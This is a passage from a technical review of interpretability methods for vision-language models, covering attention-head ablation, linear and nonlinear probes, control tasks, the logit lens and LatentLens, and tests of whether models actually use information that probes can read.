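A generative model has no single image embedding to take apart, but its attention heads also add their outputs to a running sum, from which the model computes the next word. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes heads with the model's own output vocabulary. The last step of a language model compares its internal state with one vector for each word or word piece, and *Head Pursuit* uses these vectors as its pool of candidate descriptions.

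To find color heads, the method keeps only the vectors for color words. For each head, it picks the vector that best matches the head's outputs over many images, fits the outputs as closely as it can, and then looks for the next vector that matches what remains. The head's score is the share of its variation that the color words reproduce. Unlike TextSpan, a similar method that looks for descriptions of a given head, this one starts with a concept and looks for heads.

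Basile and colleagues tested the choice of heads by multiplying the outputs of the top heads by −1. This is harsher than ablation, since an output of 2 becomes −2 instead of 0. For comparison, they did the same to ten random sets of heads from outside the selected set, each with the same number of heads per layer as that set. Matching the layers matters because damage to some layers hurts a model more, regardless of which heads are chosen.

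Reversing the outputs of 16 color heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B removed almost all color words from its captions for everyday photographs. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater." Caption quality, measured by agreement with captions written by people, stayed above 80% of its original level. Multiplying the outputs by 5 instead made words for the chosen concept more frequent, by more than 60% with 32 heads. On six image classification tasks, reversing the top 32 heads sharply reduced accuracy, while reversing random sets of heads reduced it much less or not at all. Reversing the heads chosen for handwritten digits also hurt the recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

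These results are strong evidence that the selected heads influence which words the model produces, but weaker evidence that they affect what it detects in the image. A model that stops writing "pink" may still represent the sweater as pink. A question whose answer depends on the color but doesn't name it would help show whether it does.

### Heads for perception and reasoning

In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that serve broader functions. They had GPT-4.1 break visual questions into steps, and people checked the results. This gave 5,744 smaller questions, each assigned to one of eight functions such as recognizing objects, recalling knowledge or doing arithmetic. For every head and function, they trained a small classifier to recognize from the head's output which function a question required.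 They called the 10% of heads with the most accurate classifiers the "cognitive heads" for that function.

They then scaled the outputs of these heads to almost zero, did the same to an equal number of random heads, and compared the damage. The table shows the percentage of object and scene recognition answers that were unaffected, as judged by an automatic comparison of wording and meaning.

| Model | Random heads masked | Selected heads masked |
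|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 88.8 | 76.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 91.3 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3n, E2B | 67.6 | 63.5 |
| Gemma 3n, E4B | 38.7 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 86.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.5 | 73.8 |

Masking the selected heads lowers scores more than masking random ones in every model, but the difference ranges from 4 to 69 points. For arithmetic in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the score fell from 89.8 to zero. This could mean that the model had lost a general ability to answer. Jiang and colleagues also masked the heads for an unrelated function, which lowered the score less and makes that explanation less likely.

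Their random heads are a weaker control than those in *Head Pursuit* because they match the number of heads but not their layers. Matching layers is especially important here because each classifier also received the average output of the head's layer, so a head could score well partly because it was in an informative layer. The functions also overlap, since 18% of the cognitive heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B serve more than one.

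Heads that were important on one test weren't reliably important on others. Jiang and colleagues masked the object-recognition heads and asked 200 questions from OK-VQA, which combines pictures with general knowledge. Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 54% to 7%, but the other five models changed by no more than 3 points. On arithmetic questions about pictures, masking the math heads lowered InternVL3-8B from 93% to 13% but raised InternVL3-2B from 20% to 29%. They describe a significant drop across all models, which their numbers don't support.

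### Heads that attend to the image

*Process then Retrieve* chooses heads more simply, ranking those in PaliGemma-3B by their average attention to image tokens and suppressing the highest-ranked ones. It uses Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the outputs are correct.

| Heads suppressed | Captions judged accurate | Answers judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
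| 20 | 66% | 68% |

Captions got worse as more heads were removed, but answers to questions improved slightly with 5 or 10 heads removed and returned to the starting level at 20. The improvement could be real, since removing a head sometimes helps, as it did in CLIP. It could also be noise, because the judge makes mistakes and, with 100 to 200 samples, a change of 4 points may be as few as four answers.

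The fall in captioning accuracy from 83% to 66% is too large to dismiss in this way. But without a comparison to random heads, it doesn't show that attention to the image made these heads important, because removing any 20 heads might have done similar damage. The researchers take both sets of results as causal evidence that removing these heads lowers accuracy, but only the captioning results support that conclusion.

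### An attention pattern is a hypothesis

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of work mostly on language models, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recommend using attention patterns to form hypotheses and ablation to test them. Testing is needed because the attention weight α is only one factor in the formula for a head's contribution, c(i, l, h), along with W and z. A head can give a patch 90% of its attention and write almost nothing from it, or write something that later layers don't use.

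Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, compared what attention heads attend to with what they output in four InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL models. They gave each model several photographs and asked about one of them, such as the one containing a zebra. "Pointer" heads attend most to the right photograph, and the best of them did so in 87 to 92% of cases, compared with 18% by chance. "Writer" heads produce outputs from which a small trained network can identify the right photograph. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 pointer heads were also among the top 100 writer heads.

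Park and colleagues then removed groups of heads while the models answered ordinary questions about several images. Removing heads that were on both lists harmed the answers most consistently. The effect of removing heads that were on only one list, whether for pointing or for writing, was harder to distinguish from that of removing random heads. Attention is therefore a useful first filter, but many of the heads it selects have little effect on the answer.

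The heads that a ranking selects can depend on how attention is measured. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by their attention to the relevant image region. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. When attention was measured from different words, for instance the last word of the prompt instead of the words of the question, the rankings typically shared only 49.

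The choice also affected how much the model's answers depended on the heads. Kadir and Sonntag blocked each set of heads from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. For heads found with requests such as "Find the truck." and attention from the words of the request, it fell by about 12 percentage points, far more than for any of 250 random sets with the same number of heads per layer. For heads found through the last word of the prompt, it fell no more than for random sets.

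The result differed when the researchers forced heads to attend to one part of the image. None of their selected sets steered the answer better than random heads did. The effect of a single random set ranged from −0.34 to +0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1. Comparing selected heads with only one random set could therefore show almost any difference, in either direction, depending on the random set used.

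### When an ablation misleads

An ablation measures how a model behaves when a component is disabled, which may not show what that component does in the intact model. There are several reasons for this, and the simplest is redundancy. If two heads supply the same information, removing only one may change nothing. There are far too many pairs and larger groups of heads to test them all.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a case where this may have happened. In a transformer that classifies chest X-rays, one head placed 34.6% of its attention on written annotations in 62% of the images. Removing the head affected images with suspicious annotations no more than normal ones, and changed confidence by only about 0.01 on average. The researchers conclude that ablating a single head can't detect the problem, but the result is equally consistent with the diagnosis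 never having depended on this head. Painting over the annotations moved the head's attention toward the lungs, which confirms that the annotations attracted its attention but doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on it.

Other parts of a model may also appear to compensate when a head or layer is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one attention layer was removed from a language model, a later one contributed substantially more than before. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to measure this. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

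A similar discrepancy appears in CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy was 29.6% when they averaged the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B/32, but 52.3% when they averaged the same neurons' activity in the running model, which allowed later layers to respond. They attribute the difference to self-repair.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a simpler mechanism than a backup that switches on when a component fails. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found components that oppose the main signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength. Weakening the signal therefore weakens the opposition too. In the example with the head, such a component would subtract 0.3 whenever the head adds 0.5, so the head's net contribution would be 0.2 even before the ablation. The ablation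 would then measure this net effect correctly, and the direct effect would overstate it. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. It is an open question whether the same holds in vision-language models.

Ahmad and colleagues also point out that "removing" a signal can mean very different things. Suppose a unit has a value of 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones, with 3 as neutral. Setting it to zero moves it three times as far from neutral as a real false statement would, in the same direction, and part of the resulting damage comes from this strong false signal. Replacing the unit's value with its average over a dataset may bring it closer to neutral, but that average depends on which statements the dataset contains.

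A large drop in accuracy after removing attention heads can also mislead researchers about what those heads do. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identified heads important for naming an object and heads important for locating it, with little overlap. Removing the naming heads still caused a strong drop in localization accuracy, so judging by that drop alone would have meant mistaking them for localization heads. Removing heads that mattered for neither task had little effect. The researchers attribute the drop to the model identifying an object before working out its extent, so that a failure in the first step disrupts the second.

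## Probes and what can be read from internal states

Probes test whether a given property of the image, such as the number of cows in it, can be read from the model's internal states, whereas ablation tests whether the model needs a component.

### Training a linear probe

A researcher runs many labeled images through a model, records the states at one layer and trains the probe to predict the labels from them, without changing the model's own weights. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, write the calculation in two steps. They standardize each coordinate of the state f with its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images, then compute a score for each class:

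f̃ = (f − μ) / σ

z = W f̃ + b

W holds one row of weights per class and b one constant per class, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, one score is enough. Suppose a standardized state has two coordinates, 1.2 and −0.5, and the probe for "cow present" has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.4. The score is z = 2.4 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 2.5, and the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts it to a probability of 92%. Training adjusts W and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The probe is called linear because the boundary between any two classes is flat.

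Real states have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a probe can fit its training images by memorizing accidents. Only accuracy on new images counts. Theodoridis and colleagues used street scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, which let them render the same view with and without a pedestrian. For most properties they trained on some of the simulator's towns, chose the learning rate on another town and measured accuracy on a third, so a familiar street couldn't help the probe. They also corrected for guessing:

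corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

An accuracy of 60% on a question with five possible answers and 75% on a yes-or-no question both become 50%.

### What averaging removes

An image has hundreds of patch tokens, but a linear probe needs a single vector. Most researchers average the tokens, which can remove information about where a feature appears. Suppose a truck's left blinker is on in one picture and its right blinker is on in another. If the token over the lit blinker is (1, 0) and the other 99 tokens are (0, 0), the average is (0.01, 0) for both pictures. No probe, linear or nonlinear, could tell these averages apart, although the pictures differ in the full grid of tokens.

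Theodoridis and colleagues ran this test on six small vision-language models. When they averaged the tokens across the whole image, corrected accuracy for the blinker stayed close to zero throughout the vision encoders. They then averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the two averages, and accuracy for a truck five meters away rose to about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL. The encoders had therefore kept the information in the arrangement of the tokens.

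Probe accuracy for nearby trucks jumped from about 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model, even when the image tokens were averaged. In the language model, the probe also receives the last token of the prompt, so the jump may occur where the answer to the question reaches that token.

Averaging tokens doesn't always destroy information about position, because attention can write information about the layout of a scene into individual tokens. A probe on averaged tokens from the encoder of Ovis2.5 reached 76% when predicting which side of the road a pedestrian was walking on.

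### What a high or low score means

High accuracy on new images shows that a flat boundary separates the labels, but the probe may be relying on a correlated property. If every cow in the dataset stands on grass, a probe for cows may be detecting grass. Pairs of scenes that differ in only one respect make this less likely. Theodoridis and colleagues also tested their simulator-trained probes for the presence and number of pedestrians on real street photographs, where most still worked very well. They then compared the probes' weights for pedestrians with those for traffic barrels. In most models, two probes for presence had more similar weights than a probe for presence and one for position. For the direction an object was facing, the similarity was at most 0.20, consistent with the poor accuracy of those probes.

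Low accuracy shows only that this probe, with this training data, failed on these states. In the blinker example, and in several more below, a better probe or a later layer revealed information that an earlier test had missed.

### Control tasks

A probe can also do well by learning the task itself. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents which animals live on farms. They train a probe on photographs of 40 species, and it reaches 90% accuracy on new photographs of the same species. They then relabel each species "yes" or "no" by coin flip, so that cows and tigers might be "yes" and goats and horses "no". When they train the probe again on these labels, it reaches 85%.

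The model can't represent the results of coin flips made after its training, so the probe in the control task must have recognized the species and memorized their labels. The probe for farm animals could have reached most of its 90% in the same way. Only the remaining 5 points suggest that the model groups farm animals together. If the control had reached 52%, the same 90% would have been strong evidence of that grouping.

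Random-label controls of this kind are called control tasks, and the usual citation is Hewitt and Liang (2019). Another remedy is to test the probe on species missing from the training data. The coin-flip label for cows doesn't help predict the one for yaks, so memorizing stops helping and accuracy on the control falls to about 50%.

Shuffling the labels image by image is an easier test to pass. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used this control on LLaVA-NeXT, an open generative model. In the model's vision encoder, probes trained on shuffled labels scored 4.7% for 15 dog breeds and 25.4% for four spatial relations, both near chance. These low scores rule out some mistakes in the procedure, but they were almost guaranteed, because memorizing a random label for one photo can't help a probe predict the label of another.

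Shuffled labels are more useful for measuring how well a probe can score by chance. In October 2026, researchers studying 3D reasoning probed 14 vision encoders with pictures of objects built from 10 to 15 blocks. Most tasks had only 100 objects, few enough that a probe could do well by chance. The researchers therefore retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers and used the 95th percentile of those scores as a reference. The table shows some results for SigLIP 2.

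| Property | Measure | Score | Shuffled-label reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of blocks | Rank correlation | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Number of colors | Rank correlation | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Whether the object fits in a given box | AUC | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Whether it has a column above a given height | AUC | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Whether its silhouette is symmetric | AUC | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe for symmetry scored 0.56, but more than one in 20 probes trained on meaningless labels scored at least that high. The researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Ten tasks and 14 encoders make 140 tests, and about seven would pass a one-in-20 threshold by luck even if the encoders held none of this information.

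### Linear and nonlinear probes

A state may hold information that a linear probe cannot fully recover, because no flat boundary separates the classes. Suppose one coordinate is +1 when a cow faces left and −1 when it faces right, and another does the same for a horse. The animals face the same way when the two signs match. A linear probe trained to detect whether they face the same way can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a probe that can multiply the coordinates can classify all four.

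A probe multiplies the model's internal states by learned weights, an operation the model may never perform. With enough layers and training data, a probe could learn to recognize cows from raw pixels. High accuracy from a powerful probe is therefore weaker evidence that the model has already extracted that information.

Both sides of this problem appeared in the block experiments, when the researchers tried to read exactly how many blocks there were of each of 12 colors. They counted a prediction as correct only if all 12 numbers were right.

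| Probe | Training objects | Qwen3.5-27B encoder | Gemma 4 31B encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged tokens | about 80 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Linear, averaged tokens | 900 | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| Nonlinear, attention over tokens | 800 | 61.7% | 44.7% |
| Nonlinear, one estimate per token, then a sum | 800 | 77.0% | 37.3% |

More data helped the linear probe, and letting a probe select among the tokens helped much more, so the first row alone is not enough to conclude that the encoders lose the counts. The attention probe was also still improving with more data, scoring 14.7% on the Qwen encoder with 200 training objects, 42.0% with 400 and 61.7% with 800.

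The probe in the last row estimates how much of each color every token contributes and adds up the estimates, so the probe itself does the counting. Its result of 77.0% shows that the tokens carry color information precise enough to count with, but not that the encoder has counted anything. This probe also did worse than the attention probe on Gemma 4, so no single probe design shows the upper limit of what a state contains.

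An attention probe could still read the exact counts for 65.0% of the objects after the connector, where the image enters Qwen's language model. The model's own answers were right for 3.0%. A separate test is needed to determine whether information that a probe can read influences the model's answers.

### From the encoder to the answer

Probing several stages of one model can narrow down where a failure arises. Chandhok and colleagues trained linear probes on the averaged outputs of the vision encoder, the connector and the language decoder, and compared the probes' predictions with the model's written answers. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

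| Task | Chance | Encoder | Connector | Decoder | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 common kinds of object | 6.7% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| 15 dog breeds | 6.7% | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Counting one to four objects | 25% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 25% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

For dog breeds, the encoder and the connector preserve what the answer needs. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the problem to the decoder and to the training that joins it to the connector, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. Larger decoders helped but didn't close the gap. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy in written answers rose from 31.0% with 7 billion parameters to 49.4% with 34 billion.

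It is less clear that the decoder loses information about the breed. The probe averaged the decoder's output tokens, which mainly serve to predict the next word, and the breed might be readable in particular tokens or in earlier layers. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) averaged only the image tokens inside the decoder of LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Its linear probes distinguished the thousand ImageNet categories, which include more than a hundred dog breeds, about as well as probes on image encoders trained without labels. In the same model, Chandhok and colleagues' decoder probe reached only 37.5% accuracy on 15 breeds. The choice of tokens and layer probably explains much of this difference.

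The spatial task has the opposite pattern, with better results later in the model. Chandhok and colleagues take the probe's 50% on the encoder's states as a sign that the encoder loses the arrangement of objects. But those states must have held more than the probe found, because the decoder receives everything about the picture through the encoder, and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.0% of the questions correctly. A language model without the picture got 25.6%, so the questions alone don't reveal the answers.

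Averaging is one likely reason. Another is that the encoder probe has no access to the question. If a dog stands to the left of a cat, the correct answer is "left" when the question is about the dog's position and "right" when it is about the cat's. If nothing in the picture determines which animal the question is about, a probe on the picture can tell left-or-right scenes from above-or-below scenes but must guess between the two directions. That gives 50% accuracy, and the encoders of all the models scored between 47 and 51%.

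### Information that becomes readable again

Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs*, traced an object's usual color, such as yellow for a banana, through several models. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten usual colors, then turned the photographs gray and evened out their brightness. They tested the color probe on kinds of object it hadn't been trained on, so it couldn't rely on having memorized that bananas are yellow.

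Probes on five vision encoders predicted the colors of objects in grayed photographs with 40 to 44% accuracy, compared with 76 to 82% for the original color photographs. Always guessing white, the most common color, would have been right 14% of the time. To test whether the gray images still contained color information, Chen and colleagues also grayed pictures of objects that had been recolored in unusual ways. A probe for the unusual color did little better than guessing the most common one, while a probe for the usual color still worked. The signal comes mainly from the kind of object and things that go with it, such as its texture.

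They then compared three encoders before and after they were trained as part of a generative model, and probed the visual tokens in that model's decoder. The table gives accuracy on gray images at the best layer of each.

| Model | Property | Original encoder | Encoder after joint training | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | Usual color | 43.9% | 36.8% | 42.7% |
| Molmo | Kind of object | 65.0% | 26.2% | 59.7% |
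| mPLUG-Owl | Usual color | 43.0% | 30.8% | 40.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Kind of object | 64.4% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| PaliGemma | Usual color | 43.3% | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| PaliGemma | Kind of object | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% |

After training, probes could no longer read most of the information that distinguishes objects in mPLUG-Owl's encoder, but 57.5% is readable again in the decoder. Most of the recovery happens in the connector, before the language model processes the input. With blank images, the decoder probes did about as well as guessing, so the recovered information came from the picture. Chen and colleagues conclude that training changed the format of the information without removing it, and they note that a nonlinear probe might have found more of it in the encoder. PaliGemma's encoder hardly changed, so the effect isn't a general consequence of training a vision-language model.

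### Reading states as words

Probes need labels, so they can find only properties that a researcher has thought of. The logit lens needs none. It takes a state h from the middle of a language model and applies the model's last step to it, as if no layers were left:

word scores = h · W

W holds the same vocabulary vectors that *Head Pursuit* uses to describe attention heads. The method describes the state by the entries with the highest scores. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist.

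The model's last step predicts the next word, so the logit lens may describe an internal state with a word that would follow what the state represents. In a picture of printed text, it gave "potato" for the token over the word "couch", as in "couch potato".

Krojer and colleagues propose comparing visual tokens with words in context, using a method they call LatentLens:

1. Run almost three million short image descriptions through the language model and store states for their words at eight layers, with at most 20 per vocabulary entry.
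2. Run an image through the vision-language model and take the state of one visual token at any layer.
3. Compute its cosine similarity with all the stored states, and return the five closest words with the text around them.

The comparison of the methods used GPT-5 to judge whether at least one of the five words fitted the marked area or the rest of the image. Its judgments matched those of human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. The table shows the share of visual tokens that GPT-5 judged interpretable, averaged over layers.

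| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8% | 74.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1% | 62.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 77.4% |
| Average of 15 models | 24% | 68% |

Comparing the tokens with the model's input word vectors gave an average of 32%. The logit lens does much better in the late layers of some networks, reaching 60 to 80% in the OLMo models. The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, scored lower than the logit lens in three of the four pairs above.

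A plausible explanation for the poor early results is that, even before the first layer, visual tokens resemble the states that words have in the middle of the language model, often around layers 8 to 16, more than they resemble isolated words. As with the encoder probes, a low logit lens score partly reflects the readout method. With LatentLens, 86% of tokens were interpretable in Molmo-7B, but only 33 to 35% were in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

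### What the nearest words can wrongly suggest

Every state has nearest neighbors, even one that resembles nothing in the collection. When Krojer and colleagues applied LatentLens to a connector after 100 of its 12,000 training steps, GPT-5 still judged 12% of the tokens interpretable. Against this baseline, the logit lens's average of 24% looks even weaker.

An accepted word may also describe something other than the patch. Of the accepted words, 65% named something visible in the marked area, 19% expressed a related idea and 16% named something elsewhere in the picture. Printing the words over an image would therefore not reliably show where things are.

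The surrounding text can also mislead, because only one word's state matched the token. For one token over a building, the closest description in the collection was "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof" (similarity 0.415). When Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o write variations, "grand arched beige building" scored higher, at 0.463. Someone who read only the first description might think the token recorded a black-and-white building. Finding out what it records about color would require training a probe on buildings of different colors. In 50 cases where GPT-5 had accepted the best match, the preceding words improved the description in 64% and were misleading in 8%.

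The descriptions also depend on the text collection and on the random seed used in training. Krojer and colleagues took theirs from Visual Genome, a set of captioned everyday scenes, so a chest X-ray would get everyday words. Nouns made up 45 to 50% of the matches, perhaps because such captions mostly name objects. When Krojer and colleagues retrained a connector with a different seed, the share of interpretable tokens hardly changed, but on average only 2.5 of each token's five nearest words stayed the same.

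The connector's training task matters even more. In one experiment, when it was trained only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, the share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 points, and the words that still fitted were generic ones such as "upper" and "background". The tokens' resemblance to words seems to come largely from training on captions, and a token without a good description may hold information that the collection can't express.

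Like a similarity heatmap, these descriptions show resemblance. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether these descriptions predict what the model will do. Rajaram and colleagues found that adding directions taken from the logit lens to LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens steered the model's own descriptions no better than adding random directions.

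## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe can read a property from a model's internal states even when the model doesn't use that property to produce its answer. Suppose a toy model counts an animal's legs using a state with two coordinates, the number of legs visible in the picture and the number usual for the species, and its last layer reads only the second. The state is (2, 2) for an ordinary ostrich and (3, 2) for a picture edited to add a third leg. A probe on the first coordinate gives the correct count for both pictures, but the model answers "2" both times. Overwriting the first coordinate with a 5 would leave the answer at "2", while overwriting the second with a 5 would change it.

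The probe and the model would agree every time on ordinary photographs, so their agreement isn't evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. To establish that it does, a researcher has to show that this information comes from the image and that changing it changes the model's answer.

### A readable answer that doesn't depend on the image

In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object is relative to another, as seen from the camera. They trained linear probes to read the correct direction from the model's state at the position where it answers. They then asked the same questions with a plain gray image. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

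| Direction | Probe | Model, real image | Model, gray image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| Front or back | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The model uses the image correctly only for left and right. For front and back, the image pushes it toward the wrong answer, since its accuracy is well below chance with the image and closer to chance without it. The probe does best on above and below, where removing the image does not change the model's accuracy.

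Amplifying the "above or below" signal inside the model raised its accuracy from 59% to 79%. This is weak evidence that the change recovered hidden visual knowledge, because accuracy rose by 19 points with the gray image, almost as much as the 21 points with the real one. Substituting a real photograph from a different question also left the model's accuracy on this direction nearly unchanged.

Liao and colleagues attribute the probe's 94% to the model's habit of answering "above". A constant habit can't fully explain this result, because it contains no information about which questions have "above" as the right answer. The object names do contain such information, since a lamp is usually above a table. The state might also contain visual information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Training the same probe on states from the gray-image runs would help distinguish these possibilities.

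### Pictures with an unexpected count

A stricter test changes the image so that the right answer changes too. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changes the correct count but not the question. One pair shows an ostrich with two legs and then with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but in only six of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pictures, it gave the same answer after the edit.

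At each of the decoder's 36 layers, the researchers trained a small nonlinear network to read a count from 1 to 9 from the state of the last prompt token. They trained these probes on ordinary images that the model had counted correctly, so the probes couldn't learn the edits. They then tested the probes on edited images for which the model had given the familiar count, and considered only layers whose probes were more than 90% accurate on new images. In 49.8% of these cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model, a probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50%, but later layers favored the familiar count.

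The probes are nonlinear, so they may be partly computing the count themselves. A case also qualifies if just one layer passes the test, so each picture has several chances to qualify. A useful baseline would be how often an arbitrary wrong count passes the same test.

Zhou and colleagues next measured whether changes inside the model accompany changes in its output. A margin here is the true count's score minus the familiar count's score, both taken before the softmax.

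internal change = probe's margin (edited picture) − probe's margin (normal picture)

output change = model's margin (edited picture) − model's margin (normal picture)

In a linear fit to the 197 pairs that allowed for differences between topics, the output margin rose by only 0.123 for each standard deviation of internal change in layers 12 to 23, but by 0.876 in layers 24 to 35. Some late increase is inevitable, because the model computes its answer from the last layer's state. The weak relationship in the middle layers is more informative, since a probe could often read the true count before the late layers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a LLaVA model showed the same late increase, although it began between 59% and 77% of the way through the decoder.

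These are correlations, so the researchers then used state replacement in the 3B model. They copied the last prompt token's state, one point at a time, from the run on the edited picture into the run on the normal picture.

| Where the copied state comes from | Average shift toward the true count |
|---|---|
| Output of layer 26 | 0.067 |
| Layer 27, after attention | 0.227 |
| Output of layer 27 | 0.223 |
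| Output of the last layer | 0.301 |

Copying the last layer's state reproduces the output for the edited picture, so 0.301 is the full average effect of the edit. This effect multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by e^0.301 = 1.35, which is seldom enough to change the answer. Copying the state before layer 27 produces 22% of the effect, and copying the state after it produces 74%.

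Nearly all of the jump comes from the attention step, so much of the edit's influence seems to reach the last token from other tokens at layer 27. The count that a probe can read from the last token at earlier layers seems to contribute little. But the small effects of replacing those earlier states don't prove that the model doesn't use them, because after an early replacement the last token still receives information from the normal picture's tokens, which can cancel the copied information. The experiment covers only one model, so layer 27 has no special meaning for others.

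A coarser experiment also points to the later layers. Fine-tuning the 3B model on pairs from the same collection raised its accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. Replacing only the original model's middle layers with the fine-tuned ones gave 24.3%, while replacing its last 14 to 20 layers produced most of the gain. The two models' layers were not trained together, so combining them may itself reduce accuracy.

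Zhou and colleagues also blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps. Between 29% and 48% of answers, depending on the model, stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, which asks whether a named object is in a picture, one model's overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct. They conclude that benchmarks reward answers that don't respond to visual detail. But an answer that survives blurring may still have depended on the sharp image. A model that uses visual detail when it's available and says "no" when it isn't could produce the same numbers, because all its original "no" answers would survive the blur and most of them were correct.

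### The visual insensitivity index

Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, turns blurring into a score for each question. Two programs find and outline the part of the image that the question is about, and the test blurs only that part. The index is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the next token before and after:

index = KL(probabilities with the original image ‖ probabilities with the blurred region)

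Zhang calls a question insensitive if the index is below 0.05. For a yes-or-no question, a drop in "yes" from 90% to 80% gives 0.037 and counts as insensitive, while a drop to 50% gives 0.37. Across six models and three benchmarks, 40 to 97% of questions fell below the threshold. The models tended to agree on which questions were insensitive, with an average rank correlation of 0.40.

To test whether the image encoders register the blur, Zhang selected from 200 questions the 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B had an index below 0.05. Zhang then trained a linear probe on each of the six models' encoders to tell blurred images from originals. The probes were 72 to 79% accurate on unseen images, but blurring changed the models' most likely next token in only 2 to 11% of cases.

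Zhang subtracts the share of answers that changed from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. This gap exaggerates the disconnect between encoder and answer, because a probe that learned nothing would still be right half the time. If 2% of answers changed, an encoder with no trace of the blur would produce a gap of 0.48. The way the images were selected also guarantees that Qwen3-VL's output barely changes on them, so the low rate of changed answers is a real finding only for the other five models.

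A larger problem is that the probe detects blur, but the question is about something else. A model can detect that a spoon is blurry and still correctly answer that there is a spoon. Many questions in POPE, one of the benchmarks, name an object that isn't in the picture. The region finder still marked something in at least 97% of POPE cases, and blurring an unrelated object shouldn't change a correct "no". The index is therefore good for finding questions where a local change to the image doesn't affect the answer. Edited pairs like the ostriches are better evidence that the model failed to use information it needed.

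### Estimating how many errors leave evidence unused

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, probe for the answer itself. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. One probe applies the logit lens to the visual tokens over the object and checks whether the correct word, such as "red", ranks above its competitors. A second checks whether the model has located the object. Both probes gave positive results for 84.4% of the questions LLaVA got wrong and 70.0% of those Qwen got wrong.

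Since a probe makes mistakes, the researchers also derive a lower bound by adding noise to the object and running the probes again:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (share with no evidence found, original image) / (share with no evidence found, noisy image)

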